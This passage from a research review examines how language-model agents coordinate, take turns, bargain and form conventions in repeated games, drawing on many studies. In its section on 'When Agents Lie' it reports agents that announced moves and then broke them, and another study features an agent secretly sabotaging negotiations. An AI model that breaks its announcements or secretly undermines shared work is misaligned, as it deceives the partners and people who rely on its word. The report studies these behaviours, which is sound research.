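Kang tested longer games with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from Alibaba. Two copies played the Battle of the Sexes with the usual payoffs of 10 and 7 for at least 200 rounds. From round 200 on, each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. Kang ran 20 games for each setting and scored rounds 190 to 200.

The experiment compared three kinds of agent built on the same model. The first chose its move directly, with the model's usual reasoning switched off. The second used predict-then-act prompting. In the third, the model read the history and picked from a list the strategy its partner seemed to be following. A separate planning program then simulated each available strategy against that one and chose the agent's move using the strategy that did best.

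| Share of rounds 190 to 200 | Direct choice | Predict-then-act | Strategy inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies matched, payoffs known | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies followed the target, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Copies matched, payoffs unknown | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies followed the target, payoffs unknown | 0% | 0% | 79% |

When the payoffs were unknown, each agent saw only its own reward, with random noise added, after each round. The "target" was a pattern of play that the prompt told each agent to strongly expect from its partner.

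All three agents ended up coordinating perfectly, a large improvement on GPT-4's results over ten rounds. Some of the improvement may come from the extra rounds. Kang's scores leave out the first 189 rounds, so a pair could have clashed for most of the game and still scored 100%. The scores also don't distinguish turn-taking from deference. If one copy deferred in all 200 rounds, it would earn 1,400 points to the other's 2,000, and the pair would still score 100%.

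Perhaps none of these pairs took turns. Kang describes two kinds of target for this game, one in which both players always choose the same option and one in which they alternate, but does not specify which one the experiment used. With unknown payoffs, the direct and predict-then-act agents matched each other in every scored round but never matched the target. If the target had been alternation and they had stuck to one option, they would have matched it about half the time. So either the target was one fixed option and the pairs settled on the other, or the target was alternation and the pairs alternated exactly out of step with it in all 20 games. The first explanation is much simpler, assuming that the scores for matching each other and for matching the target come from the same games.

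Kang interprets the zeros as evidence that short-sighted agents can't follow conventions that depend on future rewards. This may be right for the other games in the study, but Kang's own calculations confirm that neither kind of target depends on future rewards in the Battle of the Sexes, so impatience cannot explain the zeros there. The agents had a hint in their prompt about what to expect, but they still settled on something else. They may have ignored the hint or given more weight to earlier rounds.

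The list of strategies also limits what any success could prove. All three agents received the names and short descriptions of the allowed strategies. For the Battle of the Sexes, the appendix lists eight, including "always J", "always F", alternation starting with J and alternation starting with F. The list helps to satisfy the assumption about initial beliefs in Kang's proofs, but it also means that an agent only has to recognise turn-taking as an option, without having to devise the rule itself.

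The hint in the prompt goes further still, because it names a pattern. If two agents each expect the other to follow that pattern, and each makes the best reply, they will follow it together. The strategy-inferring agents did this reliably, which is useful for anyone who wants to give agents a convention. The result is weak evidence about whether they would have found the convention themselves.

### Remembering the answer

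Even when the prompt contains no such list, a model may have learned the answer in training. Affonso, Buscemi and colleagues, and Kang all used the payoffs of 10, 7 and 0 from the experiments with GPT-4. Affonso and Kang also used the letters J and F, though Affonso alternated them with other pairs. Akata and colleagues put the first version of their paper online in 2023. It describes the game, the mistake GPT-4 made and the convention GPT-4 should have followed. Many newer models have probably been trained on the paper or on text that discusses it. If one of them alternates in this exact game, it may be reproducing the recommended solution.

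This may not matter in practice. People also learn about turn-taking from others, and two agents that have learned from the same texts start with some idea of what to expect from each other. But remembering the rule does not settle whose preferred option comes first. Akata and colleagues included a game between two copies of their alternating program. Each copy began with the option the other preferred, and both switched every round, so they chose different options in all ten rounds and earned nothing.

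Unequal stakes would better test whether a model understands the alternation rule or just repeats it. In Romero and Zhang's game with stakes of 20 and 10, a model that always alternates would do so even if its partner clearly insisted on two turns in three. A model trying to reach a workable arrangement might accept that schedule or use its moves to propose another.

A deliberate wrong move by the partner can distinguish people who alternate rigidly from people who copy their partner. It would also show whether a model was only repeating "J, F, J, F". Both tests would show whether the model's choices depended on its partner's, though neither would prove that the model had invented the convention.

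### Cues for who should yield

Agents that cannot talk might settle a conflict by noticing a cue that favours one of them. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on the simpler problem of choosing the same option when nobody cares which one it is. They reused 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, respondents had to just pick an answer, guess what somebody else would pick, or try to coordinate.

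The coordination score was the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With four options, random answers would score about 1 and complete agreement 4.

The models beat people when told just to pick, but this is weak evidence of skill at coordinating, because similar models often agree without trying. People improved more than the models when told to coordinate. The models stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones. The models did especially badly where the obvious answer depended on cultural knowledge, but asking them to choose the most culturally relevant option brought them up to human level or above.

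More reasoning did not help the open model GPT-oss-120B, and sometimes made its performance worse. It often wrote a long justification and then used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option on the list. The experimenters had shuffled the lists, so two copies following that rule could easily choose different answers. As with the two courteous alternators, each copy had a good rule, but the rule depended on something they did not share.

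Aharon and colleagues also tested the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' preferences conflict. Two players sit at different positions on a nine-by-nine board with several discs on it. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one of the two. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value.

Each disc is therefore a Battle of the Sexes. For a disc worth 10 points, one player gets 10 and the other gets 0 if they agree on who takes it, and both lose 2 if they don't. The payoffs do not determine who should have it, but the players can use their positions on the board to decide, giving each disc to whoever is closer. This is deference based on position, and it can leave both players with a reasonable share when the discs are scattered around the board.

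The researchers paired GPT-oss models with recorded choices that university students had made in an earlier study. The larger model, with 120 billion parameters, missed about as many agreements as a simple program that gave each disc to the nearest player. It may have been using the same cue, although two players can get similar scores by different methods. These are the average payoffs under four of the prompts:

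| Prompt | Student's payoff with 20B model | 20B model's payoff | Student's payoff with 120B model | 120B model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rules | 18.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 | 28.5 |
| Cooperative | 18.1 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 29.1 |
| Greedy | 15.0 | 25.3 | 31.5 | 27.3 |
| Choose what stands out | 26.4 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.4 |

With the plain rules, each model earned 28.5 points, but the students earned 32 with the larger model and fewer than 19 with the smaller one. Someone who compared only the models' earnings would miss this difference, because the weaker model's play reduced only its partner's earnings.

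The greedy prompt lowered the earnings of both models and of the students. Both players lose when they claim the same disc, so a greedy player gains only if the other has left something unclaimed. When the smaller model was prompted to choose what stands out, the students gained 7.6 points and the model lost 4.2, so the two together did better, but the model's owner would have preferred the plain rules.

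The students' choices were fixed in advance, and the players settled every disc at once, so neither side could respond to the other or build on an earlier settlement. In a repeated version, a player far from most of the discs on one board could also accept a poor share in return for a better one on the next, which the nearest-player rule does not allow for.

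## Language models that can talk, promise and bargain

Two agents that both want the morning slot could discuss who gets it. Most of the messages in this section are cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending them and nobody is bound by them.

In theory, even cheap talk should help agents coordinate. Suppose the couple in the Battle of the Sexes, with payoffs of 10 and 7, each announce *insist* or *yield* at the same moment before a single evening out. If one announces *insist* and the other *yield*, both do as they said, and neither could gain by doing otherwise. Otherwise, they ignore the announcements and randomise as before. At equilibrium, each announces *insist* 67% of the time. Their chance of meeting rises from 48% without announcements to 71%, and their average payoff rises from 4.1 points each to 6.1.

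In a repeated game, an agent can also propose a whole schedule in a message. For example, "You take odd days and I take even days" settles who goes first and what happens afterwards.

### One sentence before each round

The silent pairs that Lorè and colleagues studied were half of a larger experiment. In the other half, each agent wrote one sentence to its partner before every round, and neither saw the other's sentence until both had written. The same four small models played four games: Snowdrift, Harmony, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a stag hunt. Lorè and colleagues described each game in six ways, for example as a business matter or as a dispute between countries. In all, 19,200 pairs played ten rounds each.

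Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages clearly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and clearly increased it in five.

Most of the overall fall came from Qwen and Granite, the two models that habitually changed their move every round. In silent Snowdrift games, the two agents in most of their pairs made the same move as each other each round, so they weren't taking turns. In 69 Qwen pairs, the agents did swap roles each round, with one earning 5 points and the other 1. If both copies were switching out of habit, these pairs took turns only because their first moves happened to differ.

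Because the switching rate can't tell turn-takers from pairs moving in step, the outcomes in Snowdrift, averaged over all four models, are more informative:

| Share of Snowdrift rounds | Silent | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both shovel | 48% | 75% |
| One shovels, one stays | 27% | 18% |
| Both stay | 25% | 6% |
| Average points per agent | 2.25 | 2.81 |

Under turn-taking or deference, exactly one player shovels in every round. Such rounds became less common when agents could send messages, so the talking agents mostly moved towards steady joint work. This was sensible, because shovelling together gives the players as much as taking turns does, and nobody has to go first. In the Battle of the Sexes, no single outcome is as good for both players as taking turns, so we can't infer from these results whether messages would help agents take turns there.

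The agents may not have been reaching agreements. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded decisions and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Four irrelevant sentences, including "Grass is green", lowered it by 7.4 points when the prompt presented them as unrelated text, but raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt attributed them to the partner. Qwen therefore responded to both the content and its apparent source. For Falcon, the irrelevant text lowered switching about as much as the real message did.

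Talking throughout the game had cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points, but Granite's latest message had almost no effect in the replays. Earlier messages, or the sentences Granite had written, may have kept it from switching. An agent that has just written "I will shovel" has a reason, largely unrelated to its partner, to stick with shoveling.

How the models responded to a message depended on the partner's behaviour. A selfish message made Gemma's next moves less steady than a friendly one did if the partner had just chosen the option that pays both players well when both choose it, and steadier if the partner had just chosen the other option.

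The researchers also looked for a component of Qwen's internal activity that distinguished friendly messages from selfish ones. Removing this component in the Prisoner's Dilemma raised switching from 6% to 70%, even though the model remained confident about each move. They did not test removing a random component of the same size, so the effect may not be specific to this one.

### Messages in the Battle of the Sexes

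Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested messages in a conflict of preference more directly, with discouraging results. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, they added messages to the FAIRGAME experiments. Pairs of GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick agents played the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7, in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. Each agent sent one message before every choice.

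Without messages, GPT-4o pairs began the ten-round games almost completely mismatched and reached moderate coordination by the end. With messages, they improved only slightly and coordinated less overall. Llama pairs improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. The main exception was in Vietnamese, where Llama pairs earned at least as much with messages as without.

These differences are uncertain because the researchers ran each setting only ten times. They also told each agent to be cooperative or selfish, as in the earlier FAIRGAME study, so a message might have reflected the assigned personality rather than an attempt to reach an arrangement. The results show how often the agents matched and what they earned together, but neither measure distinguishes turn-taking from deference.

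Llama's English messages in the repeated game averaged about 670 characters, which left plenty of room to propose a rotation. But a fresh message every round may encourage agents to negotiate only that round. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports this effect among people who played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an AI partner. When they could chat only once, before the game began, 20.9% of their messages stated an explicit rule, compared with 3.1% when they could chat throughout the game. If language models behave similarly, one conversation before the first round might be better for arranging a rotation than ten short exchanges. Neither experiment with model pairs tried that.

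### Whether agents do what they announce

A proposal to take turns is of little use if agents ignore their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play repeated games. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, announced their intended moves one after another, and then chose their actual moves in private. Each model played each game in 20 groups for ten rounds.

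Two of the games are much like the Battle of the Exes with more players. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent that volunteers gets 0 points and the others get 1, but if nobody volunteers, all five agents lose 5 points each. In El Farol, named after a bar that is fun only when it isn't crowded, an agent that goes out gets 10 points if at most two go and loses 5 otherwise. An agent that stays home gets 0.

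Both games have good solutions that need no enforcement. If one agent volunteers and the other four hold back, none of them gains by switching alone. The same is true if two agents go to the bar and three stay at home. Because the agents announced in sequence, the later ones could choose their announcements to fit the earlier ones. The agents could have rotated the roles from round to round, averaging 0.8 points each in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 4 in El Farol.

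| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma: broken announcements | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: average points | −0.73 | −1.39 | −0.38 |
| El Farol: broken announcements | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| El Farol: average points | −0.88 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, all three models did worse than if every agent had volunteered every time, which would have given each agent 0. Claude's average implies that nobody volunteered in between 28% and 38% of its rounds. If the agents had ignored the announcements and randomised at equilibrium, that would have happened in about 11% of rounds.

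Results were especially poor in the first round, when Claude and Llama groups both averaged −5 points, which means that no agent in any of the 40 groups volunteered. Yet about 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents had said they would. An agent that hears several others offer has an obvious reason to leave the job to them, but the job goes undone if every agent reasons this way.

GPT-5.2 followed through on its announcements more often at first, but the share it broke rose from 10% in the first round to about a third by the fourth. In most of these cases, its private plan had matched its announcement. It may have backed out because another participant had offered, but the experiment did not test this.

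Llama's agents behaved more strangely in El Farol, almost always announcing that they would go to the bar and then staying at home. The payoffs imply only one visit to the bar in 1,000 opportunities. The agents' private plans nearly always included this mismatch from the start, although the plans may not accurately record how the model chose. Bluffing about going out could make sense for an agent that wanted to keep the others away and have the bar to itself, but it doesn't help an agent that intends to stay at home.

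Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent among four Llama agents in the El Farol bar game. Claude averaged 7.4 points a round when it announced first and 8.6 when it announced last, while the Llama agents averaged 0.04 in both cases. In effect, Claude went to the bar most nights while the others deferred to it, and the second place there usually went unused. The researchers describe payoff gaps in El Farol as minimal, but their detailed results contradict this.

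Claude could keep its promises when all the agents wanted the same outcome. In a game called Weakest Link, where all five agents do best if everyone makes the maximum effort, Claude agents kept every announcement and earned the highest possible score in every round. The same model broke most of its announcements when one agent had to accept a worse role.

### Dividing things by bargaining

Agents that bargain can make offers, reject them and trade one item for another, rather than only choosing between two fixed outcomes. One standard of fairness is that the result should be envy-free, meaning that neither agent would rather have the other's share. If two agents divide one day at the laboratory machine, whoever gets the afternoon envies the other. If they divide two days and each takes one morning and one afternoon, neither has reason to envy the other. Turn-taking can therefore be fair in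 this sense even when no single day's division is.

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine versions of language models negotiate over items the two sides valued differently. They judged the results by total value, envy and how much an agent could have gained by bargaining differently. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, both now old, offered the best compromise between total value and fairness. A rigid bargaining strategy called "Tough" revealed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

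Newer models reach agreements easily but often leave value unclaimed or divide it unevenly. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) covers 160 buying and selling tasks. Claude's agreements came close to the highest possible total value in 21.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4's in 14.5%. Only about 8% of either model's agreements were both efficient and fair. The fairness standard was lenient, since an efficient deal could meet it with a 72% to 28% split of the gains.

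*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports on more than 5,000 negotiations, some about dividing items, among over 30 models. Stronger models increased the total gains but also took more from weaker partners. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its bargaining.

Sometimes one role in a negotiation has the advantage. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with small OpenAI models in negotiations where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 would suit both sides. People usually settled around the midpoint. When the models could exchange only numbers, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini consistently settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer all the gains. If the agents took turns as buyer and seller, the gains might even out over several deals, but an owner who always sells would still get none of them.

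Agents can also benefit from making the first offer. In an experiment reported in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), participants negotiated over 100 points with a person or a GPT-based agent. The side that made the first offer had a substantial advantage, especially when people bargained with the AI. People also made less generous offers to the AI than to other people. They were more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI when its earnings might go to another participant, which is closer to the situation of an agent bargaining for its owner.

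Bargaining from scratch each time also takes longer than following a settled rule. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Some kept haggling over the price after they had effectively settled the quantity.

### What agents carry over from earlier deals

Agents that meet repeatedly could argue for taking turns ("you had the better share last time") or appeal to precedent ("let's do what we did before"). Several studies from 2026 examine repeated negotiation, but none directly tests whether an earlier settlement decides a later conflict. They also don't measure whether agents trade a concession today for one tomorrow.

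Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied a setting close to the one this report covers. Five agents representing different organisations negotiated a series of projects, and each deal needed four votes. One agent secretly aimed to make the talks fail. After every negotiation, the others updated a score for how much they trusted each participant. They soon identified the saboteur, but this raised the rate of agreement only when their instructions explained how to use the scores, and then by up to 23 percentage points.

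The agents carried only the scores into the next negotiation. They could remember that someone was unreliable, but not who had given way over the budget last time. With no record of previous terms, they could not repeat a settlement or ask for a concession in return for an earlier one.

Other experiments let agents learn about their opponents. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes agents that adapt to the same partner over repeated sales and resource exchanges. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent deals with the same suppliers for a simulated year. Each supplier has a fixed lowest price for each product, so an agent that remembers its best past deal should open the next negotiation at or below that price, at least with an honest supplier.

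The buyer is using history, but this is hardly a precedent in the sense of a convention. The buyer remembers the old price because it shows how low the supplier will go, and will try to get a lower one. Under a precedent, both sides would expect the earlier terms to apply again, and that expectation would protect the supplier as well as the buyer.

The closest thing to an appeal to precedent appears in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which studies a repeated game in which agents can keep the peace or go to war. Communication reduced war overall. In public messages, agents often pointed out that the game had already reached its second, third or tenth period, and treated this as evidence that they could trust one another. But they were citing a history of mutual restraint, which was good for everyone, not one of one side yielding to the other.

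Their style also depended heavily on the model. Almost half of GPT-5's public messages contained language about dominance or striking first, compared with 0.2% of Claude Sonnet's. Sonnet appealed to trust and relationships in 37% of its public messages.

Experimenters could test precedent directly by giving the first morning to agent A in half the pairs and to agent B in the others, then introducing a second machine with the same conflict. If the agents followed precedent, the one given the first morning would tend to get the better slot on the new machine, whereas the other agent would tend to get it if they took turns.

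### Mediators and contracts

Agents that cannot rely on one another's promises might do better with an arrangement that binds them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to help players cooperate in four social dilemmas, which are games where players are tempted to defect, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It did not test the Battle of the Sexes.

With repetition, agents kept the same partner and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. With reputation, they changed partners every round but saw the new partner's recent record. In one version, they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

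A mediator is a program that agents can let choose for them. It follows a public rule, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates to me, and otherwise defect". A contract makes agents pay one another depending on what they do. The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all voted for the proposals they approved of, and a random draw broke any ties.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in every combination and scaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. They also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most.

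| Help available | Average score, equal mix of models | Average score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best in the original mix of models. Repeated interaction worked nearly as well once users had abandoned the less successful models, which is encouraging for agents that have no one to enforce an agreement. But cooperation was much weaker when partners kept changing, and extra information about other agents' histories did not help.

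These scores don't measure how well the same tools would resolve a conflict of preference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents can all aim for mutual cooperation and only need a way to make it safe, whereas in the Battle of the Sexes they disagree about which outcome to aim for. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, contracts and sufficiently long repetition can all support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. Football and the ballet both qualify, because both players prefer either one to the equilibrium in which they randomise, so the theorem doesn't help them choose between the two.

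A contract could remove the conflict by having whoever gets their favourite evening give the other player 1.5 points. Both then score 8.5 at either event, the same as under turn-taking, and they only have to choose the same one. A mediator could achieve the same average by tossing a coin and sending both players to the winner's choice.

The agents would still have to agree on the contract or the mediator, and each might propose one that favoured itself. CoopEval's procedure would break a tie between two such proposals by random draw, like a public coin toss. Without such a procedure, the agents would face a second conflict of preference, over the rules.

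Even a contract that everyone accepts can divide the gains unevenly. Under contracts in the original mix, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that Claude was sometimes too nice to less cooperative partners.

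## Groups of language models and unequal conventions

Two agents can settle a conflict by talking or bargaining, but in a large group most agents never deal with each other directly, so a convention has to spread from one meeting to the next. Some agents may do worse under that convention than others.

### How a name spreads

Researchers often study this process with the naming game, in which agents have to agree on what to call something. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) compares language models with the classic version, in which each agent keeps a list of words that starts empty. At each step:

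1. The computer picks a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker offers a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words.
4. If the listener doesn't have it, the listener adds it.

No agent sees the whole group, yet the deletions eventually leave everyone with the same word.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes the best-known version with language models. Two randomly chosen agents simultaneously pick one letter each from the same list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt lists an agent's last five meetings but never mentions a group, so the agent has no reason to think its partner keeps changing.

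The researchers tested groups of 24 copies of a single model. The models were three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. Every model's groups came to agree on a letter. This took about 15 rounds for all but the oldest model, Llama 2, and each agent had one or two meetings a round on average. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

Every letter carries the same reward for every agent, so the game has no built-in conflict of preference. It can show how a precedent spreads but not how fairness arises, because the agents would gain nothing by taking turns.

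### A bias that appears only in the group

Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that showed no clear favourite when they had no history. If chance alone had decided the winner, each letter would have won about equally often.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 initially chose M 50.8% of the time, which could easily be chance. After one meeting, it nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched from one that hadn't. But after two failures, an agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting, agents chose M 56% of the time overall. M then matched more often, which led still more agents to choose it.

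In a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used 11 pairs of socially loaded words, such as "husband" and "wife". To simulate very large groups, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

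Chance mattered less as groups grew. In one comparison, GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size and in every run at the largest. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also found that larger groups had less random drift in a game without rewards.

The model's bias makes it harder to identify a precedent by restarting the group with no history. A large group of copies might return to the same convention every time, even without a rule of rank or seniority. If the two words stood for options that favoured different agents, the bias would decide which agents did better.

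### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how many dissenting agents it takes to change a settled convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only successful meetings where both agents played the same one of two letters, then added agents that always played the other. When they added enough of these agents, the rest of the group switched.

Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. For the language models it ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, depending partly on which letter the group had started with. In the Llama 3 groups of 48, 2% is a single agent. Agents in those groups remembered only three meetings instead of five, so they had less history to displace. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any determined agents.

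A minority that never changes its letter uses the same tactic as a player who always insists in the Battle of the Sexes. But in the naming game, the majority can switch without ending up worse off. The majority might hold out longer if the new convention gave it the worse outcome, so we can't infer from these thresholds how easily a minority could take the morning slot for itself.

### Have the models seen this game before?

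In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents may be reproducing results they learned in training. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code limits an agent's options to the last word that matched, which makes repeating that word trivial.

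*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) gives the original researchers' response. When they asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. An agent that believed this should keep using its first successful letter, so different pairs in a group would settle on different letters and the group would never reach a common one. The groups did agree, so the agents must have adjusted to later partners. Textbook knowledge also can't explain why one letter beats another, or why a group gives up a successful letter when a minority keeps using a different one.

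That defence is good for the group-level findings but weaker for the individual agents' rule, which was roughly to repeat what worked and otherwise copy the partner. A model could easily have learned that rule from its training text, and simple programs with similar rules also reach agreement. Barrie and Törnberg themselves draw a parallel with economics students, who are more likely than other people to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

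The origin of the rule matters less for studying how precedents spread than for studying turn-taking in the Battle of the Sexes, where a model may just be repeating the textbook answer.

### Neighbours and memory

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours. They compared eight networks, four with short paths between agents and four with tighter clusters, and varied whether agents remembered their last two, five or ten meetings. Each of the 432 runs used Gemini 2.0 Flash and lasted 1,600 meetings.

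| | Short paths, memory of 2 | Short paths, memory of 10 | Clusters, memory of 2 | Clusters, memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings that matched at the end | 99.6% | 85.2% | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Meetings before the group settled | 419 | 615 | 926 | 190 |

Here "settled" means only that the number of letters in use had stopped changing much. Clustered agents with long memories settled quickly because different clusters kept different letters. In both kinds of network, longer memories left more letters in use, since agents held on to outdated experience.

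Agents that linked different parts of a network matched less often than their peers because they kept meeting partners who followed different conventions. They lost points even though no agent had any reason to prefer one letter over another, so some agents can do worse than others without a conflict of preference.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that a rule of picking the letter partners had recently used fitted the agents' choices better than a rule of picking the letter that had earned the highest rewards. This is some evidence that the agents acted on expectations about others, as a convention requires, although the two rules often predicted the same letter.

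The same kind of network can make a convention easier to overturn. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) again used recorded probabilities to simulate groups of up to 100,000 agents. In the network where the number of connections per agent varied most, determined agents could typically overturn a convention if they made up 3% of the group and held the best-connected positions. They needed to make up 16% if placed at random and 35% if placed in the least-connected positions.

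The connections between agents can also change which convention wins. When any two of 10,000 simulated GPT-4o agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in every run. When each agent could meet only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 95% of the time.

### Competing for scarce capacity

Agents that want the same limited resource have a conflict of preference. In an experiment in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a resource such as electricity. The system could supply only one or two units a round, and more requests than that overloaded it.

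An agent scored 1 point if it requested a unit and the system could meet every request, or if it held back and the system overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents couldn't talk, but they saw how many had made requests in recent rounds. Four agents sharing two units could have averaged 0 points each by taking turns in pairs, which was the best the group could do.

With four agents and two units, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same companies. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to request a unit, the rate would have been 31%.

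But the scoring rule gives a selfish agent a reason to request more than half the time. If the other three decide by coin toss, an agent that requests wins half the time, when at most one of the others requests, while an agent that holds back wins an eighth of the time, when all three request. In the equilibrium where all four randomise, each requests a unit about 65% of the time and the system overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this, and the larger ones were worse.

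With three agents and one unit, the agents' scores barely reflect the danger of overloading. Two requests overload the system, but the agents' total score is the same as with one request. In some runs, the experimenters also reversed each decision with a probability of 15%. With four agents, that would disturb even a perfect rotation in 48% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson report that three "tribes" emerged:

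| Type | Agents | Share of rounds with a request | Average longest wait for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 74 | 85% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 42 | 59% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 38 | 20% | 74 rounds |

The researchers pooled 154 agents from 43 separate runs and used an algorithm to sort them into types by how they acted. The types are not factions, because most agents of the same type never met and none could recognise the others.

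The conservative agents seem to lose out under a convention of deference, and some went 100 rounds without a unit. Their behavior may come partly from the prompts, which gave many agents a personality. Of the agents told to be cautious and avoid crowds, 58% ended up in the conservative group. The overload rate was 25% when all three agents in a run had the cautious prompt, compared with 89% when all three had the optimistic one.

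The result for larger models is also doubtful. In the four-agent runs with larger models, 19 of the 20 agents were of the aggressive type, whose members contributed to an overload in 21% of rounds on average. But overloading a two-unit system takes at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that the average agent contributed in at least 54% of rounds. The 21% and 72.5% figures can't both be right if they describe the same runs.

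### Choosing a pub

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia contest, which tested a more sociable kind of conflict. The agents came from 25 teams and were all built on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. In one of the contest's five settings, friends want to go out together but prefer different pubs. They can talk beforehand, and a pub may close without warning. This is much like the Battle of the Sexes with conversation and more players. Another setting includes rounds of Chicken.

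Across the contest, the average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers had labelled each scenario in advance with the skills it seemed to need. Needing coordination and needing to follow conventions each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Those scores measure success at cooperating, not whether one friend always got their favourite pub. The model is also far behind current ones, and some teams said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios.

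### How a meaningless label can divide a population

A group can settle its conflicts smoothly at some members' expense. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young showed how this can happen without any real difference between the winners and losers. In their model, which *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) revisits, pairs of agents divide a prize, here 100 points. Each asks for 30, 50 or 70 without knowing the other's request. If the requests total more than 100, neither gets anything.

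| Points received | Partner asks for 30 | Partner asks for 50 | Partner asks for 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Ask for 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Ask for 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent remembers what recent partners asked for and usually makes the request that would have earned the most against those requests. Each agent also has a visible tag, such as Blue or Gold, that doesn't affect the payoffs. Agents keep separate memories for partners with each tag.

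Suppose a Blue agent's last ten Gold partners happened to ask for 70 six times, 50 twice and 30 twice. Against them, asking for 70 would have earned an average of 14 points, asking for 50 would have earned 20, and asking for 30 would have earned 30. The Blue agent therefore asks for 30.

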